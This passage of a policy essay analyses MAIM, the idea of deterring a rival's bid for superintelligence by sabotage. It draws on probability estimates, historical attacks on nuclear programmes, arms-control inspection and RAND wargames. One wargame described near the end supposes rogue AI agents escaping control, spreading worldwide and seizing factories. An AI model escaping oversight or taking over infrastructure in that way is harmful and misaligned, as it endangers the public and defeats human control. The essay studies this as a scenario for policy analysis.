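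Suppose that a government values dominance at 100 and spends 2 on each attempt to achieve it. If sabotage stops 95 percent of attempts but does no other damage, an attempt is still worth 5 − 2, or 3. Sabotage would have to stop more than 98 percent of attempts to deter the government. But if the government loses another 20 each time an attempt fails, stopping about 82 percent is enough. The RAND critics overstate their case when the sabotage is physical, because a state that stopped voluntarily would keep its data centres and could still earn money from them. Still, with a prize this large, the saboteur would have to stop nearly every attempt or add punishment. Abecassis thinks it would need punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

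Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more fragile than this suggests. Frontier systems need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending all of this would take money and time that a company would otherwise spend on research. They argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would push that state towards safer methods. If the state fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, the others would at least have clear evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it is more modest than the claim that sabotage would prevent a bid for dominance.

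Delay might be enough if the saboteur is close behind. If AI capability doubled every month, a six-month delay would cut a nine-month lead from about a 500-fold advantage to an 8-fold one, provided that the saboteur kept working at full speed. That would protect the saboteur from domination without stopping anyone from building superintelligence. It would also give the leader good reason to retaliate, because the saboteur would be catching up by holding the leader back.

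AI projects may also become harder to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies learn to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence will depend on threatening missile strikes alone. Governments would then lose their less escalatory options, and with them most of their chances to back down.

### Whether anyone would risk it

A state can deter sabotage just as it can deter other attacks. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could prefer a possible future of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be riskier than a cyberattack. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would know was carrying a conventional warhead, so American officers might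 mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear attack.

Existing norms also favour the state that is building AI, because training a model is an ordinary commercial activity and bombing a foreign company's computers is not. Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this criticism confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance of power. They expect opinion to change as more officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the taboo on attacking a rival's civilian industry would have to weaken before the crisis came, and Delaney thinks this might not happen in time.

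Secrecy could make sabotage less dangerous to the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney counted uncertain attribution as a weakness of MAIM, since a state cannot retaliate without knowing whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. They also say that if talks fail, a state can use a limited attack to signal that a rival has crossed a line. It is difficult to keep an attack secret and also use it as a signal. AI training runs go wrong for ordinary reasons, and an attack does not work as a warning if the victim mistakes it for a software fault. If the victim does recognise the warning and its sender, it also knows whom to retaliate against.

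A government unsure whether sabotage would work or have lasting effects might do nothing, or might launch only small attacks that annoy its rival without slowing it much.

### Why critics say it turns nuclear deterrence upside down

A nuclear power with a secure second strike could safely wait after receiving a doubtful warning. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" this logic because it depends on a constant readiness to strike first, whereas nuclear peace rested on the futility of doing so.

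| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| How a government knows | Satellites and radars detect missiles | Spies and analysts estimate progress |
| When the threatener must act | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What it loses by waiting | Little, if enough of its weapons survive | Perhaps its last chance to act |
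| What happens if it attacks and succeeds | The victim retaliates with surviving weapons | The victim loses the project it was counting on |

Waiting is much more dangerous in the AI case. The RAND critics warned that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could use it to block any later attack. A state close to superintelligence would therefore want to hurry, and its rival would want to strike early. The critics foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. An essay for the Lowy Institute concludes that the advantage of being first gives each side an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI.

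Cold War governments hid missiles in submarines, which made a first strike pointless and so made both sides safer. Putting an AI project beyond rivals' reach would instead frighten them, because they could not stop it. In this respect data centres are more like Cold War cities, which the superpowers left largely undefended under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The comparison is imperfect, because destroying a city left the enemy's missiles intact, so there was nothing to gain by doing it early, whereas destroying a data centre might remove the threat itself.

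Hendrycks and Khoja say that they used the nuclear comparison mainly to explain the idea, and that MAIM stands on its own. They describe it as pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and want it to last only until states can agree on something easier to verify. They add that MAD worked even though its assumptions were often shaky. These points are fair, but the comparison loses much of its appeal if MAIM works differently from MAD, because the long nuclear peace is then not evidence that MAIM would be stable. Iran is also a poor model for a contest between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. And most sabotage under MAIM would normally be classed as preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the rival would not be about to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja avoid this difficulty by arguing that a bid for superintelligent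 dominance can itself be an act of war.

Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, which would copy the Cold War more closely because it would protect AI industries instead of leaving them exposed.

### A 25 percent chance

Delaney later put numbers on the argument in his analysis for IAPS. He assumed that the United States was ahead and China was the potential saboteur, and divided the prediction into three claims:

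- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gave this a probability of about 70 percent. By disempowerment he meant that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power.
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months. He put this at about 60 percent.
- If China does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He put this at about 60 percent too.

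Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

Delaney thought China would watch American progress closely but might find it hard to take the idea of a decisive advantage seriously. Many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so an American success could surprise them. He thought the case for sabotage was strong but expected institutions to resist it, though less if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. He thought most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. An American president could also present a halt as a response to the country's own safety worries. China would probably have to restrain its own AI work in return, since sabotaging a rival while racing ahead would invite escalation.

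The remaining 75 percent covers three outcomes: a 30 percent chance that China does not expect disempowerment, a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to act effectively, and a 17 percent chance that it sets back American AI by six months or more but the United States refuses to give in. Delaney describes his 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. On his own definitions, that chance is 42 percent, because the delay comes before the American decision and so the 17 percent also counts.

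The next table changes one of his numbers at a time.

| Change to the estimate | China acts and the US backs down | China acts and the US does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% |
| China expects disempowerment: 40% | 14% | 10% |
| China expects disempowerment: 90% | 32% | 22% |
| China acts effectively: 30% | 13% | 8% |
| China acts effectively: 90% | 38% | 25% |
| US backs down: 30% | 13% | 29% |
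| US backs down: 90% | 38% | 4% |

Anything that makes China more fearful or more willing to act raises the chance of both a settlement and a confrontation. Only the American response changes their relative odds. If officials in Beijing are as relaxed as reported, the 70 percent estimate may be too high. At 40 percent, both outcomes become unlikely, and the United States most likely carries on without effective interference.

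### Why the numbers move together

Delaney treats the three claims as "largely independent", but notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. Their probabilities can be multiplied even if the claims are dependent, as long as each probability takes the earlier claims as given. Independence does matter when changing one probability while holding the others fixed, as in the table.

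Suppose the United States promises severe retaliation for any sabotage and means it, reducing the chance that it backs down to 30 percent. If China's behaviour stayed the same, the chance of a settlement would be 13 percent. But if the promise also halved China's willingness to act, to 30 percent, the chance of a settlement would be only 6 percent. The chance of a confrontation would be about 15 percent instead of 29, so the promise would have made both a settlement and a confrontation less likely.

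China might also be good at guessing how the Americans would respond. In a hypothetical case, there is a 60 percent chance that the American government is cautious and certain to back down, and a 40 percent chance that it is defiant and certain to refuse. If China acts 90 percent of the time against a cautious government and 15 percent of the time against a defiant one, it still acts 60 percent of the time overall, but nine times out of ten it does so against a government that will back down. The chance of a settlement then rises to 38 percent, and the chance of a confrontation falls to 4 percent. Good intelligence about American intentions would therefore be very valuable to China, and a bluff that hid those intentions would be dangerous to everyone.

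Stronger evidence that superintelligence brings lasting dominance would affect all three claims. China would be surer of the danger and readier to run risks, but the United States would also want superintelligence more. If China's expectation of disempowerment rises to 90 percent and its chance of acting to 80 percent, while the chance that the United States backs down falls to 40 percent, a settlement is 29 percent likely, hardly more than in the original estimate, but a confrontation is 43 percent likely. On these assumptions, more fear of domination would mostly produce more conflict. Fear of losing control of superintelligence would probably do more to encourage a settlement, since it would make building it less attractive to the leader as well as more alarming to the rival.

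If American leaders foresaw sabotage and never made the bid, China would have nothing to delay, and Delaney's second claim would be false even though MAIM had worked. His estimate may therefore understate the chance of restraint, though he recognises that fear of sabotage might lead the United States not to race, or at least not visibly. The estimate also leaves out Russia, which he thinks may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage because it has less hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal its rivals' AI.

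### Whether a standoff would be worth having

A government that believed the prediction would still have to decide whether to encourage the standoff. Delaney compares three outcomes: a sabotage campaign that ends in nuclear war, a sabotage campaign that ends in a joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. The choice depends on how bad the war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much worse an American government would find a future shared with China.

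Suppose the US government values a safe future under American leadership at 100, a safe shared one at 80, and either nuclear war or a loss of control at 0. If a race has a 50 percent chance of ending safely and a slowdown an 80 percent chance, the race is worth 50 and the slowdown 64. The government should then prefer a standoff that leads to a slowdown if the chance that it ends in nuclear war is below about 22 percent. If the race is 90 percent likely to end safely and a slowdown would raise this only to 95 percent, the government should prefer the race even if the standoff carried no risk of war. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is therefore about how hard superintelligence will be to control.

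The choice between maintaining a standoff and trying to win also affects security policy. Someone who wants the standoff would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see the projects and disrupt them without using missiles, whereas someone who wants the United States to win would fortify the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Deliberately weak security also makes it easier for thieves other than Chinese agents to get into a laboratory, which conflicts with the deterrence strategy's other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

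## What states did when rivals neared a decisive weapon

No government has yet had to decide whether to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, so Delaney's estimate of what China would do is an informed guess. Many governments, though, have had to decide whether to stop an enemy from developing nuclear weapons. In peacetime they usually considered an attack and decided against it. When they did attack, the target was almost always a weaker country without nuclear weapons.

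### Who attacks nuclear programmes

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps began collecting every known case since 1941 in which a state had attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analyses the cases up to 2000 in which the target did not yet have nuclear weapons. It counts an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

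*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, counts 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, with mixed results. Most took place during wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers hit the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but leaves out American missile strikes on Iraqi plants in 1993 and 1998.

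Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes seven cases before 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking the nuclear programme of a rival that did not yet have nuclear weapons, but held back. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the American defence secretary was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, but a diplomatic deal temporarily ended the crisis.

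The peacetime cases are the best guide to AI, because a country already at war risks little more by also attacking a reactor. Few peacetime cases are known, and the list is surely incomplete, because governments hide plans they abandon and nobody can count the programmes that countries never started for fear of attack.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found three factors that made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly authoritarian government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. Fox and colleagues later reran their data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and have very different interests, so two of the factors apply to an attack by either side. The third, an authoritarian target,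 applies only to an American attack on China. Every strike on an unarmed state hit a non-democracy, which suggests that an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than the reverse, even though China is behind.

In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's accounts of individual decisions, in which the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. Both findings could be right if leaders consider attacks freely and weigh the consequences only when they have to give the order. The dataset left out targets that had nuclear weapons, so it cannot be used to determine whether nuclear retaliation deters attackers.

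Covert attacks on nuclear programmes are more common than airstrikes. A researcher writing for Lawfare identified 70 attacks on such programmes since 1942, with assassination the most frequent method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyber weapons. Governments unwilling to attack openly may therefore still try covert methods, an assumption behind the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder.

### The American monopoly

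From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which is probably the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage. Some prominent people wanted to preserve this monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government never adopted either idea.

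Many American officials thought that starting such a war would be wrong. The monopoly also gave the United States only a limited advantage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and the Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by occupying much of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one that August. Some Americans kept calling for preventive strikes in the 1950s, by which time the Soviet Union could retaliate.

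The prospect of a Chinese bomb worried President Kennedy so much that his government considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities, or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, without success. The following year a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the next month.

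This decision fits the theory of preventive war well, since officials expected a modest shift in power and a damaging fight. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because officials who made a similar study of a rival's AI project might conclude that the shift would be enormous, and they would then lose their best reason for waiting.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier but had few means of delivering one. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviets attacked China's nuclear facilities. The question was partly a probe and partly a threat. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to evacuate Beijing that autumn. The threat also helped persuade them to hold talks, but these were about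 the border, and China kept building nuclear weapons.

### Israel's strikes and the attacks on Iran

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known preventive attack on a nuclear programme. It destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, then refused to give Iraq's nuclear programme further help. But Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the attack prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but forced it to take a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

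Israel's 2007 strike on Syria went better for Israel. Syria was building a single reactor with North Korean help, and after the strike it bulldozed the ruins instead of rebuilding. Few governments complained. President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request asking the United States to bomb the site. He thought the U.S. air force could easily destroy it, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

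In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Iran had also spread its nuclear programme over many sites, perhaps including some unknown outside the country, and had the expertise to rebuild quickly. The first of these conditions changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran fired on each other's territory, and Israel attacked in June 2025. Israel also killed several nuclear scientists and openly took responsibility, which Georgia Tech described as a departure from the usual practice of targeting scientists covertly.

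The United States joined in and dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the bombs reportedly did significant damage, but a classified American assessment suggested that they might have delayed an Iranian weapon by only a few months. American and Israeli attacks continued in 2026. Perry World House (2026) concluded that the two countries' efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its nuclear programme had not so far succeeded.

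Fuhrmann and Kreps were therefore too optimistic about restraint, but their doubts about whether an attack would work still look well founded. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges. Iran recovered because its scientists knew how to build more. If a rival bombed an AI company's data centre, the company would similarly keep most of its researchers and probably copies of its models, although it might wait a long time for new chips.

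### Whether the target already had nuclear weapons

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the most relevant cases are those in which the target already had them too. Fuhrmann identifies three in which people or governments contemplated an attack: American calls to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet threat to China in 1969, and Libya's hope of bombing Dimona after the Osirak raid. The only actual attack he names came in 1991, when Iraq, already under heavy bombardment by an American-led coalition, fired Scud missiles at Dimona that came nowhere near it.

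| Would-be attacker and target | Who had nuclear weapons | What the would-be attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Attacker | Did not attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Attacker | Considered attacking, then let China test |
| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | Neither, though Israel was very close | Made plans but did not attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Both | Threatened an attack |
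| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Attacker | Destroyed the reactor |
| Iraq and Israel, 1991 | Target | Fired missiles in wartime and missed |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Attacker | Destroyed the reactor |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025–26 | Attackers | Bombed many sites |

No state on this list attacked the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would have no real precedent, although the victim might see less reason to risk a nuclear war over a data centre than over a missile silo.

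The states that attacked in peacetime also had nuclear weapons already and wanted to stop a weaker enemy from getting them. This supports Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, although the United States, which did not attack to preserve its monopoly in the 1940s, is a large exception. Egypt, which was behind, made plans to attack but did not carry them out. If AI follows the same pattern, the country that is behind will fear domination most and be least able to act on that fear.

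### The agreement that failed

The first proposal to control nuclear weapons came while the United States still had a monopoly on them. In June 1946 the American financier and diplomat Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and its inspectors could go wherever they needed to. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

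The Soviet Union instead wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before governments discussed controls. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to abandon their own project and open their country to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and then to trust a future American president to give them up. The Soviet plan required the Americans to give up their lead without being able to check whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. This was the commitment problem again, and this time neither side could rely on the other's promise. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

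Stalin might have rejected any plan, since he wanted his own bomb and his scientists were already working hard on one. But a country ahead in AI would also face the problem of sequence. If it offered to share control of superintelligence after its rivals had stopped their projects, they would have good reason to suspect a trick.

### The agreements that succeeded

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, which each superpower feared could help the other strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. A defence that can stop 100 missiles would be nearly useless against the full 1,000, but it might stop all 100 survivors. A missile shield could therefore tempt its owner to attack, and a rival that saw one being built would want more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty allowed each country two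 defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a later agreement reduced this to one site.

John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have historically used arms control for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. The treaty gave the United States a real advantage, because the Senate had come within one vote of stopping work on the American missile defence system in 1969, and without a treaty the Soviets might have kept building defences while the Americans gave theirs up. Leaders could sign out of self-interest, since the treaty restrained their rival at least as much as it restrained them.

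The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for limits on superintelligence, because fear of a decisive weapon led to restraint. But the superpowers gave up a missile shield that neither was close to building or expected to have soon, and each could still destroy the other with or without the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it had more confidence in its technology and less fear of Russia. A state that believed it was months from superintelligence would find stopping much harder.

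The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, favoured the states that were already ahead. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the five promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty together during the Cold War. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared these challenges could lead to war between them.

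Most countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it let only five states keep nuclear weapons. Many had no realistic chance of building a bomb and were glad to know that their neighbours would not build one either. Several that could have built one had American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew and built its own. Those five states have been slow to meet their commitment to pursue disarmament, and the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome document.

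The United States and China could strike a similar bargain over AI, and might well find it easier to stop other countries from building superintelligence than to limit themselves. This would reduce the number of projects that could lose control of their AI. But each of the two would still fear being dominated by the other, and other countries would be vulnerable to both.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

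Governments rarely agree to limit arms, even when both sides would be better off avoiding the expense of an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can show it is complying by letting inspectors in. They argue that the main obstacle is that an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal where a country's forces are, how weak they are, or how to attack them.

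Their model has one state that might build a weapon and another that monitors it. In any period, the first state can pay k to try to build the weapon in secret. It succeeds with probability λ, in which case it gains G, and if it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ. Success also reveals the cheating, because the new weapon quickly becomes known. Either way, a state that the monitor catches loses S, the benefits it was getting from the deal. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, it will keep its promise if

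(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 10 percent, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 40. The monitor then needs a 22 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is decisive and G rises to 100, the monitor needs an 89 percent chance. If instead G stays at 40 but the weapon is easier to build, so that λ is 20 percent, it needs a 63 percent chance.

These numbers set a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, above which the monitor would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that maximum were 70 percent in this example, the two states could agree to limit the ordinary weapon, but any inspection system strict enough for the decisive one would reveal too much to be safe.

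Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could not counter. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would get no further ahead than it would have in an open race, and until someone cheated both sides would save the cost of racing. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends mostly on how much else the inspectors would learn. The result assumes that a state makes only modest progress between checks, which might not be true during an intelligence explosion.

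Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and proving this could have prevented the 2003 invasion. But inspections also threatened Saddam Hussein's safety. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The sites that inspectors most needed to see included his palaces, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. He obstructed inspections to protect himself, American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded.

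Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed because they would have exposed how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France less believable.

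The superpowers also worried that inspections would expose their secrets. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviets hide less but would also reveal more about the United States. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which also produced the ABM Treaty, succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then count missile silos. Satellites could not keep track of small mobile missiles, so a treaty to ban intermediate-range ones needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this at its own sites. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections, with a sensor at a Soviet factory that could recognise banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

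Coe and Vaynman make a strong case that this trade-off matters, and the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But how severe the trade-off looks to leaders seems to depend partly on how much they want an agreement. Soviet leaders had long treated inspections as a grave danger, but in the 1980s they decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and they accepted inspections. Better sensors helped, and so did the government's greater willingness to reach an agreement.

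### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret military programmes, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people. An agreement to limit it would therefore impose large losses on those companies and their customers, who would lobby against it. But a government has fewer military secrets to protect in a commercial data centre than in a missile factory. Perry World House adds that AI companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them more easily than to those of a classified programme.

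AI is also useful for almost everything. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is everywhere, they see more secrets. AI in general has both problems. Aircraft were similar in the 1920s, when the great powers failed to limit them because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

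Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. A country could also keep the project's computers separate from its military's, so that inspecting the project would reveal little else. This was a good argument in 2024, but it is weaker now that AI does so much of the companies' research, because the same data centre could serve customers and help design the next model on the same day. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train superintelligence with much less computing power.

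Past agreements mostly limited things that people could count, such as battleships, silos and interceptors. Governments can count AI chips too, and most proposals for an AI agreement rely on checks on computing power. But counting chips doesn't capture improvements in algorithms, which can make AI far more powerful without more chips. New ideas did not increase the power of existing battleships nearly as much. A thief can also copy a finished AI model, which is impossible with a warship or plutonium.

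Finally, other countries can detect a nuclear test. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the northern Pacific collected radioactive dust, and within weeks Truman told the public that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. Superintelligence might arrive without any comparable event. Johnson's advisers could accept a Chinese test in 1964 because a country with one bomb still needed years to build a usable arsenal. A government that waited for proof of a rival's superintelligence might not have that time to respond.

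## What wargames, simulations and surveys show

No government has yet had to respond to clear evidence that a rival was close to superintelligence, but officials have rehearsed similar crises in wargames. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask groups of current and former officials and analysts how the United States should respond to an invented AI emergency. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to an average of 13 or 14 players per run.

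### A Chinese crash programme and an American claim

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a contest for superintelligence. Players first hear from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company reports that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs and recommend a course to the president.

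Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente with China. This fits the theory that fear of domination encourages racing while fear of losing control encourages restraint. But the players already had these fears before the exercise, and someone who distrusted China might have both played down the safety risks and favoured confrontation, so the exercise cannot show that changing a leader's fear would change the leader's policy.

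Players also disagreed about how much it would matter to be first. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players' beliefs about the benefits of being first also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Burdette and Demelash similarly found in their analysis of preventive attack that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter a great deal. The exercise also raises the concern that the leaders most convinced of the danger would be the most inclined to bypass the procedures through which others might correct them.

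Many of the players' ideas were for speeding up their own side's AI development. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. In the simplest version of Root's mathematical model of the race, by contrast, each side ends up sabotaging the other. Real advisers have more options than the sides in a simple model, and helping a domestic company is much easier to recommend than attacking a nuclear power. If real governments acted like the wargame's players, they would first respond to a rival's bid for AGI by racing faster.

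The players had trouble judging whether China could reach AGI in 12 months and whether the American company had already done so. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted the government's help. Players wanted a way to assess quickly whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. They also disagreed about how long they had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

Everyone in these exercises advised the United States, which appeared to be ahead by the second turn. China's government would then have had the most reason to fear domination, but nobody had to decide on its behalf whether to sabotage the American company. Two Moonshots is therefore better evidence about how a leading state might treat a challenger than about whether a frightened challenger would attack.

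### Blaming China or blaming an AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, with 50 players in all, over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, an unexplained cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

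During the first turn, players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

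The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. They therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

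Waiting for better evidence was difficult because players in all four runs feared further attacks. They said that uncertainty about what was coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. For example, if mobilising against an innocent China would be three times as bad as seeking cooperation with a guilty one, a government should mobilise only if it is more than 75 percent sure that China was responsible. But if the danger of another attack makes the two mistakes look equally bad, it should mobilise as soon as it is more than 50 percent sure. In the game, a group that mobilised against China in the first week would have learned in the second that China was not responsible.

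The contrast between the first and third rows gives some reason to hope that fear of losing control could bring rivals together. However, the players were responding to an AI that had already escaped and was hurting everyone. Before such a disaster, loss of control is only a forecast, which one government may find much less convincing than another. The players also had in mind cooperating on an emergency defence of computer networks. Agreeing to stop building more powerful AI would require both countries to give up something they wanted, possibly for many years.

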